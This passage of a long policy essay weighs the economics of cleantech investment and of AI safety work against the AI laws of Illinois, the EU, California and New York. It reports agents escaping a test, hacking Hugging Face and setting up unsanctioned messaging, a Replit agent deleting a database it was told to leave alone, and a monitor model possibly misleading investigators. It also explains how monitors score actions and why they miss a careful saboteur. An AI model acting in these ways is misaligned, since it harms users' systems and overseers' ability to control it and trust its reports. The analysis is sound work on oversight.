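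The comparison includes only about 35 clean energy companies. If investors made equal numbers of deals before and after the vote, the fall from 4.9% to 3.7% is a drop from about 20 companies to 15, which could easily be chance. The 41.5-point effect is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 81 points. Eleven of the clean energy companies exited, but the researchers knew the exit value for only three. For the last row of the table, they assumed that every undisclosed exit returned less than five times the investment.

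The election can't explain most of the bust either. Clean Energy Trust counted nearly 120 new companies raising a first major round in 2008 but fewer than 30 in 2009, during the financial crisis and before Brown won. Total cleantech funding fell more slowly because investors kept supporting companies they already owned.

van den Heuvel and Popp think investors had lower standards before the vote. While investors expected a carbon price, even a mediocre clean energy company looked likely to find customers. Once that hope faded, only stronger companies could raise money. This would explain why the later group did better even though both groups spent nearly all of their lives without a national carbon price.

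*Determinants of Venture Capital Investment in Clean Energy* (Zhang 2022), a summary of the study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a different explanation: the earlier companies fared worse because the expected law never came. If so, they may have been good companies whose plans needed a carbon price, such as a factory that could make money only if coal power became more expensive. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because nobody saw how these companies would have done under the law.

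Energy markets were also changing for other reasons. Natural gas and solar panels were getting cheaper, the Copenhagen climate summit failed in December 2009, and investors were learning from their early losses. These changes affected clean energy much more than information technology, so using information technology as the control group doesn't remove their effects. They could have made investors more careful in 2010 even if the Democrats had kept the seat.

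If either reading is right, the investors who expected the most help from policy made worse investments. The price they paid can explain why. Suppose a startup will be worth $100 million if a climate bill passes and $20 million if it fails, and investors think the bill has a 60% chance of passing. A fair price is 0.6 × $100 million + 0.4 × $20 million, or $68 million. An investor who pays that gains 47% if the bill passes and loses 71% if it fails, and breaks even on average. To profit from policy, the investor has to buy before other people expect it, or judge its chances better than they do.

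### Strong demand may not produce huge winners

Clean energy companies have produced the very large returns that venture funds rely on less often than companies in other sectors. van den Heuvel and Popp find that 1.6% of clean energy companies that raised a Series A returned at least ten times what their Series A investors put in, compared with 2.1% in information technology and 2.6% in biotech.

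The gap widens among the largest successes. Opower, the best clean energy investment in the data, returned 56 times the Series A money. Thirty-six information technology companies and three biotech companies returned more than 100 times. Facebook returned 832 times and Uber 781 times.

The paper attributes this to market power. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so its users find it hard to leave, and a patent can keep competitors away from a new drug for years. But electricity from a startup's wind turbine is the same as everyone else's. A carbon price would raise the income of every clean generator, including the startup's competitors, and those competitors would then build more. Average returns might improve, but no single company would find it easier to dominate the market.

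Companies that can distinguish their product, as Tesla and Nest did through their brands, have done better. Gaddy and colleagues estimate that investors in Tesla's 2004 Series A, which predates the period they studied, had made 26 times their money by the day Tesla listed in 2010. They also find that the ten best cleantech investments of 2006 to 2011 returned 8.6 times the money invested, compared with 11.6 times in software and 4.2 times in medicine. Clean energy could therefore reward an investor with exceptional judgment, but most investors will not pick the ten best companies.

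Even a very profitable exit can be a poor guide to a company's prospects. In 2022 van den Heuvel and Popp cited Nikola, an electric truck maker, as a sign that cleantech could now produce very large returns. Nikola's 2020 listing had valued its Series A shares at 125 times their cost, but the company filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

### Some policies attract money and others improve exits

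Carbon taxes, subsidies and official targets affect startups in different ways. *Not All Policies Are Created Equal* (Liu, 2024), a National University of Singapore study, compares the number of new climate policies in each country with venture deals in sustainable companies worldwide between 2000 and 2022. Policies that impose costs, such as carbon taxes and emissions allowances, were followed by fewer deals but more successful companies.

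| Type of policy | Number of venture deals | How the companies fared |
|---|---|---|
| Imposes costs (carbon taxes, allowances) | About 8% lower after four years | Share that exit up 0.7 points for companies founded six years later |
| Pays money (subsidies, tax relief, guaranteed prices) | Almost 5% higher at first, lower after four years | Fewer later funding rounds |
| Regulates (building codes, product standards, required audits) | Nearly 10% higher at its peak, after an early dip | Mixed results for exits, fewer inactive companies after two years |
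| Supports or sets targets (strategies, emissions goals) | No significant change | Share that exit down 0.6 points at first |

Each figure is the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of new policies. Cost-imposing policies also raised the share of funded companies that eventually had an exit, so investors seem to have become choosier. After new regulations, a smaller share of funded companies were brand new, which suggests that the money went mostly to established ones. Renewable electricity rose by about 6% after regulation and about 3% after cost-imposing policies, while subsidies and targets had no clear effect on it.

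The study counts policies without measuring how strict they are. A carbon tax of €1 a tonne counts the same as one of €100, so the 8% fall is hard to apply to any particular law. The study also treats an exit as a success without data on how much the investors received.

Investors made fewer clean energy deals after the Massachusetts election because they no longer expected a carbon price, which seems to conflict with the result for carbon taxes. My best guess is that the results differ because investors in 2009 were anticipating a law that nobody yet had to comply with, whereas Liu counts policies that governments had adopted. An expected carbon price lets investors imagine a large market, but once it takes effect it raises costs for many businesses, including some of the startups, and shows which startups can sell at the new prices. Neither study tests this explanation.

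Noailly, Nowzohour and colleagues (2024), in *Heard the news?*, measure policy by how much newspapers write about it. They trained software to find articles on environmental and climate policy in ten US newspapers from 1981 to 2019, then compared the amount of policy news in each quarter with venture funding for 35,637 startups. On average, a cleantech startup had a 6.2% chance of raising money in any quarter. When policy news doubled, that chance rose by 1.4 percentage points in the following quarter, an increase of about 23%. News about climate change in general made no significant difference once they accounted for policy news.

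A newspaper index rises when journalists take more interest in a subject, even if the law stays the same. To check for this, Noailly and colleagues used the number of enforcement staff at the Environmental Protection Agency to isolate the part of the index that reflected actual policy. The link with cleantech funding remained. This fits the earlier example of the paper mill, whose reason to buy a filter depended on the likelihood of an inspection. The researchers do not claim to have proved causation, because cheaper technology or greener consumers could increase both policy news and investment.

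Their study and the Massachusetts election both suggest that stronger policy attracts venture money, but the study doesn't show whether the investors made a profit. In the cleantech bust, strong policy and heavy investment were followed by losses. In the Singapore study, the only policies linked fairly consistently to better exits also reduced the number of deals.

### What happened when the United States cut its support

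A government can also withdraw a policy after investors have relied on it. Mukanjari and Sterner's *Do markets Trump politics?* finds that renewable energy companies lost value on the stock market when Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 and gained when Joe Biden won in 2020. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, by Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues (2026), separates the effect of uncertainty about future policy from that of news that policy is becoming stricter or looser. It estimates that a 50% rise in uncertainty, about as much as over the 2016–2020 election cycle, lowers US output by 0.5% and also reduces investment. Those figures are for the whole economy, and a startup that needs a subsidy to make its first sale is probably more exposed than most businesses.

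The budget law of July 2025 was the largest reversal of American climate policy so far. It treated technologies very differently.

| Support | Under the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 credit for buying an electric car | Until the end of 2032 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| 30% credit for household solar panels | Until the end of 2032, then at lower rates | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
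| Credits for wind and solar farms | Into the 2030s | Construction must have begun by 4 July 2026, or the farm must be running by the end of 2027 |
| Credit for clean hydrogen | Construction must begin before 2033 | Construction must begin before 2028 |
| Credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal plants | Into the 2030s | Full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, with limits on foreign suppliers |
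| Credit for clean transport fuels | Until the end of 2027 | Extended to the end of 2029 |

The law also kept the tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide and most of the tax credit for U.S.-made solar panels and batteries.

Investors had good reason to expect cuts, but it was hard to predict which technologies would lose support. Before the law passed, Heatmap, an energy news site, reported wide agreement that wind and solar would survive a change of policy because they were already cheap. It thought newer technologies, especially energy storage, were in more danger. Congress did almost the opposite, winding down the credits for wind and solar farms while keeping the one for batteries. An investor who predicted the rollback and moved money from solar into batteries for safety would have been acting against the advice of the time.

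Much of the damage came before the law took effect. E2, a business group that supports clean energy, counted about $22 billion of US clean energy projects cancelled or reduced in the first half of 2025. Sunnova and Mosaic, two large companies that financed home solar panels, filed for bankruptcy in June, as did Powin, which built large battery systems. The House had already passed a harsher version of the bill in May, so fear of the law may have made it harder for them to raise money. But all three had other problems. High interest rates had hurt home solar lenders since 2022, California had cut payments to households for their surplus power, and new tariffs had made imported batteries more expensive.

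More failures followed. Natron, a startup making sodium-ion batteries, closed in September 2025 after failing to raise enough money, even though battery makers had kept their tax credit. Pine Gate Renewables, a solar developer, filed for bankruptcy in November. Carmakers also took large charges as they scaled back their plans for electric vehicles. Ford announced about $19.5 billion in December 2025, and Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, announced about €22 billion in February 2026. Both sold fewer electric cars than they had expected, and the loss of the tax credit for buyers was one of several reasons.

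Venture funding did not dry up as it had in 2009. Investors made several very large deals in the months after the law passed, mostly in technologies whose credits had survived. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, raised $863 million in August 2025. Base Power, which installs batteries in Texas homes, raised $1 billion in October. X-energy, a nuclear company, raised $700 million in November, and the geothermal company Fervo raised $462 million in December. The surviving credits may have helped, but technology companies also needed huge amounts of electricity for AI data centres and were willing to sign long contracts for it. A few large deals are also weak evidence that a young company with an untested product could raise a Series A.

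Shares in established clean energy companies also did well in 2025, when the S&P Global Clean Energy Transition Index, which covers companies in many countries, rose by more than a third. American policy had weakened, but less than many investors had feared, and demand for electricity was growing.

The law's full effect on wind and solar will take years to appear. A developer that began construction before the July 2026 deadline generally has four years to finish and still claim the credit, so many suppliers will have subsidised customers until about 2030. Returns on startups from the early 2020s will take even longer to judge, because many are years away from an exit.

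A ten-year venture fund that starts today will span five congressional elections. If each new Congress had a 10% chance of repealing a policy that the fund's companies need, the policy would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting all ten years. The 10% is only an illustration, but the 2022 law's electric car credit was meant to last ten years and lasted about three.

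## Who pays for AI safety work today, and what do they buy?

When the United States cut its climate support in 2025, some clean energy companies lost customers that policy had brought them. Few AI safety companies have ever gained customers that way, so their sales today are a reasonable guide to *b*, the buyer's own benefit. Some of these companies are growing fast, but most of their customers pay to prevent harm to themselves. Donors fund much of the outside work on catastrophic risk.

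Safety companies and non-profits do five main kinds of work, and only some of it bears on catastrophe.

| Product | What it does | Who mainly pays | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing, or red-teaming | Attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards | Developers and businesses | Direct if the testers look for help with weapons or major cyberattacks, otherwise slight |
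| Guardrails | Filter out harmful requests and answers | Businesses | Slight, because developers mostly build their own filters for the gravest misuse |
| Monitoring | Watches what an AI agent does and stops or reports suspicious actions | Businesses | Direct if it works on an agent that is hiding something |
| Model evaluation | Measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave | Developers, donors and governments | Direct for tests of dangerous abilities or loss of control, none for tests of legal or financial skill |
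| Interpretability | Examines what happens inside a model | Investors, and some developers | Possibly direct, but still largely research |

Companies that sell red-teaming can do very different work. One checks whether a shop's chatbot gives away discounts, and another checks whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen.

### Businesses that use AI

An AI assistant used by a bank's staff might reveal customer records or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Suppose a monitoring product costs the bank $300,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million leak from 4% to 1%. This reduces the bank's expected losses by $600,000 a year, so the bank buys the product even if no law requires it.

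Startups that sell this protection have found customers. In 2025, established security and networking companies acquired at least five of these startups.

| Buyer | Startup | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650–700 million, according to press reports |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million, according to press reports |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | About $260 million, according to press reports |
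| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million, according to press reports |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |

Unlike most cleantech investors, investors in AI security can point to acquirers that already sell to the same customers. But all five startups mainly sold protection against attacks and leaks that would harm the customer itself.

### Frontier developers

Developers buy a lot of testing. Alice, a company that red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised $140 million at a disputed valuation in August 2026, in a round led by Apax Digital (Dina 2026, in *Schwartz*). Irregular, which tests how well models can hack, raised $80 million in 2025. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026.

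Vals AI raised a $40 million Series A in August 2026, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. It measures how well models do work in law, finance and software development, and keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that developers pay Vals to test their models and that its revenue has grown eightfold since 2025. Vals could still be a small company, since eightfold growth from $500,000, for example, would bring its revenue to only $4 million. Vals also tests models for biosecurity and cybersecurity, but its legal research scores don't help anyone assess the risk from pathogens.

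Together these four companies raised $460 million from investors in 2025 and 2026. This funding shows only that the investors expect customers, as cleantech investors did in 2008.

Anthropic has started to pay for an outside check that is more relevant to severe risk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Anthropic will embed staff from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is funding the work directly because it considers the work urgent, but in the long run it would prefer the money to come from governments or a shared pool.

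OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors, all of which work on severe risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
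- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR are small. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two person-years of work. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, that would cost about $1 million. METR takes no money from AI companies, so OpenAI is giving it access without paying it.

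It is also hard to say how much of this is private demand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the four assessments, in the same week that California sued it over incidents in which it had lost control of its agents. No law obliged OpenAI to sign the agreements, so they fall outside the definition of policy-created demand. But OpenAI was under heavy political pressure, and may not have agreed to the assessments without it.

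### Governments and donors

METR, a US non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022. Companies, governments and the public use its findings, but donors provide most of its money.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would fund tests of whether frontier models can act as autonomous agents. METR received $13.6 million in contributions that year. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC.

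The increase is smaller than it looks if donors pay over several years. Over three years, $71 million comes to about $24 million a year, less than twice the 2024 figure. Even so, METR has far more money than it was asking for nine months earlier, and its main difficulty seems to have changed. In an older post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explained that a shortage of funds limited METR's hiring, especially since AI companies were offering such high pay. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR now struggles to hire enough researchers despite the new money. More demand won't produce much more evaluation until more people can do the work.

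Governments provide a smaller part of METR's income. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess loss of control. Vals has started a programme to evaluate models for US federal agencies.

AI companies give METR free credits for their models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. That amount equals 3% of the donations METR received in 2024. METR used one of the models to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them. The work took six days. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 a thief used up about $600,000 of free credits that a developer had granted it. An evaluator without free credits would need a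 much larger budget to do the same work.

METR limits who can fund it to protect its independence. It once accepted donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI companies. It now refuses any from employees of frontier developers, which excludes the people who best understand its work.

Other non-profits depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds difficult mathematics tests for AI, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch would have trouble replacing a funder of that size if it stopped giving, whereas a company with fifty customers can carry on after losing one.

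### Why private demand stops short

If the model behind the bank's assistant helped a stranger build a biological weapon, the bank would bear almost none of the damage, so it has no reason to pay for a test of that danger. The model's developer would bear more of the damage, but still only part of it.

A safety company could try selling only to AI developers, but there are very few of them. Suppose ten developers each spent $20 million a year on outside testing, and one startup won 30% of that market, or $60 million in annual revenue. If a buyer paid ten times revenue, the startup would sell for $600 million, and an investor who had put in $5 million and still owned 12% would get $72 million. That is more than fourteen times the investment, an excellent result by most standards, but the venture fund described at the start of this reference needed its one big winner to return fifty times.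 If this startup were its big winner instead, the fund would turn its $100 million into $107 million over ten years.

Developers also do much of the work themselves. The Next Web reports that OpenAI uses 20% of its computing power to monitor its own systems. A developer's own staff can see unreleased models and training data without a contract or a security review, and unlike an outside company's staff, they won't be working for a rival the next month. This in-house work matters for safety and shows that *b* is well above zero, but it doesn't bring safety companies any customers.

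In-house work has a further advantage if the danger starts before a model's release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that public release is no longer the most important barrier. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training, which they can do only if the developer gives them access. Outsiders may also lack the materials for a realistic test. One tester told Axios that his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws to check whether a model can exploit them. He said each would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and his team would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million, not counting the testing itself. A frontier developer dismissed him, suggesting that its model could search the open internet for flaws instead.

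Even a willing buyer can't easily tell whether an AI safety product works. Opower could compare the electricity bills of households that received its reports with those of households that didn't. But a safety product might halve each developer's one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster. If ten developers used it for ten years, they should expect 0.05 disasters instead of 0.1. They would most likely see none either way, so a useless product would probably have the same record. Buyers who can't tell good work from bad tend to choose the cheaper option, which makes it hard for careful companies to charge for the extra care they take.

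Buyers must therefore rely on tests, which also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from tests about settings they don't cover. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, added that evaluations are less accurate for several agents working together than for a single model, because more things can affect the result.

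### The case that customers will come anyway

Ralston argues that safety pays because people won't use what they don't trust. He points out that passengers boarded aeroplanes about five billion times in a year because decades of work had made an inherently risky act feel routine. He expects AI's growth to stall unless somebody makes AI feel routine too, and he sees an opening for startups in every industry that uses it.

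*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, suggests that as AI takes over more of the economy, AI safety could reach a share of the AI market similar to IT security's share of the IT market, which is about 5–10%. If businesses spent $400 billion a year on AI, that would be $20–40 billion. According to the post, the share could be much lower if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

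It also argues that founders who care about catastrophe should enter this market early, because companies driven only by profit would wait until the demand was obvious, which may be too late for a danger too severe to learn about by experience. For-profit companies can also raise money faster. Mawby and Landes, in an essay published by BlueDot Impact, note that one AI startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give out in a year. They add that revenue is a useful check on whether anyone wants the work, whereas a non-profit can spend years on the wrong problem as long as it keeps persuading its funders.

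Mawby and Landes also question whether frontier developers are the only customers who matter. A card payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and any of them can stop a fraud. A request to an AI agent likewise passes through several companies' software before it has an effect. If a safety check at any of those points helps, there are many thousands of possible customers.

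These writers have something to gain from being right, because Apollo sells monitoring tools and Mawby is building a safety company. Ralston's aviation example also supports regulation at least as well as it supports the market. An airline that crashes a plane loses the plane, its passengers and much of its future business, yet governments still don't let a new airliner carry passengers until they have certified its design.

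### Did cybersecurity grow from private losses?

Demand for cybersecurity arose largely without regulation. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya shut down the computers of the shipping company Maersk and cost it up to $300 million. A company that has read about such an attack does not need a regulator to tell it to buy protection.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly general assumptions, a firm should spend at most 37% of its expected loss from a cyberattack on preventing it. A shipping company with a 2% yearly chance of losing $300 million to an attack has an expected loss of $6 million, so it should spend no more than about $2.2 million. Because the calculation uses only the firm's own loss, the most it should spend in its own interest would be the same even if the attack also cost its customers $3 billion, unless they could make the company pay for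 their losses.

Cybersecurity did much worse where the losses fell on other people. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of home cameras, video recorders and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. That October, attackers used such devices to overload a company that directed internet traffic, which cut off many users from Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. The cameras still worked, so their owners hardly noticed. They had no reason to pay extra for secure cameras, and manufacturers had no reason to make them. A British law banning easily guessed default passwords took effect in 2024.

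Law also supports some spending on ordinary corporate security. Since 2003, California has required companies to tell people when hackers steal their data, and most other places have followed. Companies could once keep quiet about this harm to their customers, but these laws made it expensive and embarrassing for the companies too. The $300 billion that Ralston cites is therefore partly policy-created demand, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

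An AI catastrophe looks more like the Mirai botnet, which mainly harmed people other than the owners of the infected devices, than like NotPetya, which harmed the companies it infected. Unlike most of those device owners, though, an AI developer would notice. Cybersecurity therefore gives good reason to expect a large market in protecting businesses from their own AI agents, but much less reason to expect one in protecting everybody else.

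### Would a monitor for coding agents also catch sabotage?

The best reply to this objection is that one product could serve both markets. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that tools built for today's models will largely work on more powerful ones, and that tools built for everyday failures will help with severe ones. If so, banks and software companies could pay for most of the development of a tool that later prevents a catastrophe. The post describes safety monitoring as the most obvious candidate, but notes that this has "not yet been verified in practice".

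Apollo, for example, is building a monitor for coding agents, which read a company's files, write software and run commands. Such a monitor is usually another AI model. It reads each action before or just after it happens and scores how suspicious it is. Above a certain score, it blocks the action or asks a person to check it. Customers want this because agents make expensive mistakes. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

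In the severe version of this failure, an agent inside a frontier developer deliberately weakens a safety test or copies the model to an outside computer. Much of the monitor would carry over to that case, because it would need the same access to the agent's commands, power to block them and queue of alarms for people to check. Some of the warning signs are also the same. A connection to an unknown server should raise an alarm whether the agent is confused, hijacked or acting on its own plan. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised way to send each other messages, and a monitor built for a bank might well have flagged that.

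The argument is weaker where the agent is trying not to get caught. The Replit agent did not try to evade a monitor, so a product could catch nearly every mistake of that kind and still miss a careful saboteur. The monitor may also be unreliable for the same reason as the agent. METR used an OpenAI model to read the records of the Hugging Face attack, in which a version of that model had taken part. The Next Web reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A company that sells monitors built on the same few frontier models would have this problem with every customer.

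Customers will also ask for the wrong monitor settings. Suppose a software company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful mistakes. The company can set its monitor to flag more actions or fewer.

| Per day | Cautious | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost of checking every alarm, at $20 each | $21,800 | $3,400 |
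| Loss from missed mistakes, at $500 each | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $26,800 | $18,400 |

The company chooses the quiet setting and saves $8,400 a day, or about $3.1 million a year. Now suppose a frontier developer faces a saboteur who could cause $1 billion of damage, and assume, generously, that the monitor catches sabotage as often as it catches mistakes. The cautious setting is 20 percentage points more likely to stop an attempt, which is worth $200 million. That justifies the setting's yearly cost if the chance of an attempt each year is above about 1.5%. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, it gains $20 million and should pay for the extra caution only if the chance is above 15%. A monitoring company that listens to its customers will therefore work on reducing false alarms, and will develop skills that are partly the wrong ones for catching sabotage.

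The post from Apollo describes this kind of drift as getting pulled sideways. A company might start by selling safety evaluations to developers, then find that developers pay more for tests of their models' abilities or for practice tasks to train the models on. Or it might find that developers are too small a market and turn to business customers whose problems have little to do with catastrophic risks. At each step, the founders can tell themselves that the extra income will pay for safety work later.

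The carry-over claim can at least be tested. Researchers could tell a capable agent to sabotage a project without getting caught, then compare a commercial monitor, improved using years of customers' accidents, with a plain monitor that uses the same underlying model. If the commercial monitor caught many more of the attempts, investors in ordinary monitoring would have good reason to think they were also reducing catastrophic risk. Apollo's work at OpenAI is close to half of this test, since it will assess whether OpenAI's own safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. But it won't show how well a product built for banks would have done.

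## Which AI laws oblige anyone to buy safety work?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to bring in outside assessors, and they could let those agreements lapse without breaking any American law. As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that will require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. In the European Union, most of the largest developers have signed a code that already commits them to outside testing, with some exceptions. The other rules require developers to do safety work themselves or publish information about it, which brings safety companies few customers.

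### Illinois will require a yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it is the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers.

The Act's main duties apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, the company must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack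 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Every year from the same date, the company must also hire an outsider to check that it is meeting these duties. The audit works as follows:

1. The developer chooses an auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees the relevant documents in full, though the developer can insist that it read them on site and copy nothing.
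3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The rule on financial interests would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, one of its investors, for as long as Anthropic holds its shares.

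The auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. If the developer's framework commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the developer ran the tests and acted on the results. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests or judge whether they were good enough. This compliance check is a different product from the red-teaming, monitoring and interpretability work that most safety companies sell today.

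A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year and brings the developer no benefit beyond avoiding the fine. Three years of audits would cost $15 million, while skipping all three would cost at most $7 million in fines, if each missed audit counts as one violation. In the purchase condition, *f* would be too small to close the gap, and a developer that cared only about the fine would pay no more than $1 million for its first audit.

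Large developers will probably comply anyway, because openly breaking a safety law would damage their reputation with customers and regulators. Both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Act (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). But the small fine gives developers little reason to buy a more thorough audit than the law requires.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. From then on, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The state can also charge $1,000 for each day a statement is late, but neither these charges nor the developers' share of the costs goes to safety companies.

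### Europe requires testing, and its code brings in outsiders

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose systemic risk, and the law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

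These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models must comply by 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a few million dollars in Illinois. The developer's own staff can do all the work that the Act requires.

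In July 2025, the Commission published the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to give developers a recognised way of showing that they comply with the Act. The Code goes further by committing signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

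The second exception could matter a lot while METR and other evaluators struggle to hire. The Code also doesn't require a signatory to pay its evaluators, so a non-profit that refuses developers' money could do the work. Still, no other rule in this section comes as close to requiring a purchase today.

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act, but it can do so without an outside evaluator.

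The AI Act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or guiding medical equipment. An amending law of July 2026 delayed these rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses like recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The maximum fine is again 3% of turnover or €15 million. Developers of most stand-alone systems can certify their own compliance, but makers of medical devices and some biometric systems will have to pay for approval by an outside body. This is policy-created demand, but the checks mostly concern ordinary faults, such as a wrong diagnosis, rather than catastrophe.

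### California and New York mostly require disclosure

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It uses the same thresholds as the Illinois Act, much of whose text comes from SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A developer that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, but it must publish basic information about the model and report incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

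SB 53 mentions outside evaluators but does not require developers to hire any. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and publish the extent to which they took part in assessing each new model. It could comply by reporting that they took no part. Having to disclose this might embarrass a developer into hiring an evaluator, much as breach-notification laws pushed companies to spend more on cybersecurity, but nobody has measured such an effect in AI.

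An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The late start was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025). A later Assembly analysis lists the audit requirement among several provisions that the bill's backers dropped to reduce opposition. Less than a year after SB 53 became law, Illinois passed an audit requirement that starts in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

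New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the act doesn't require an outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in Illinois.

Both laws may lead to some extra spending on staff who write frameworks and run tests. That could make models safer, but most of the spending will be in-house at the developers.

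### California is regulating auditors before anyone needs one

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out audits in California of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign an employee who was responsible for the same subject at the client in the previous 12 months. A safety company that helps a developer design its safeguards therefore couldn't audit them afterwards, and might have to choose between the two kinds of business.

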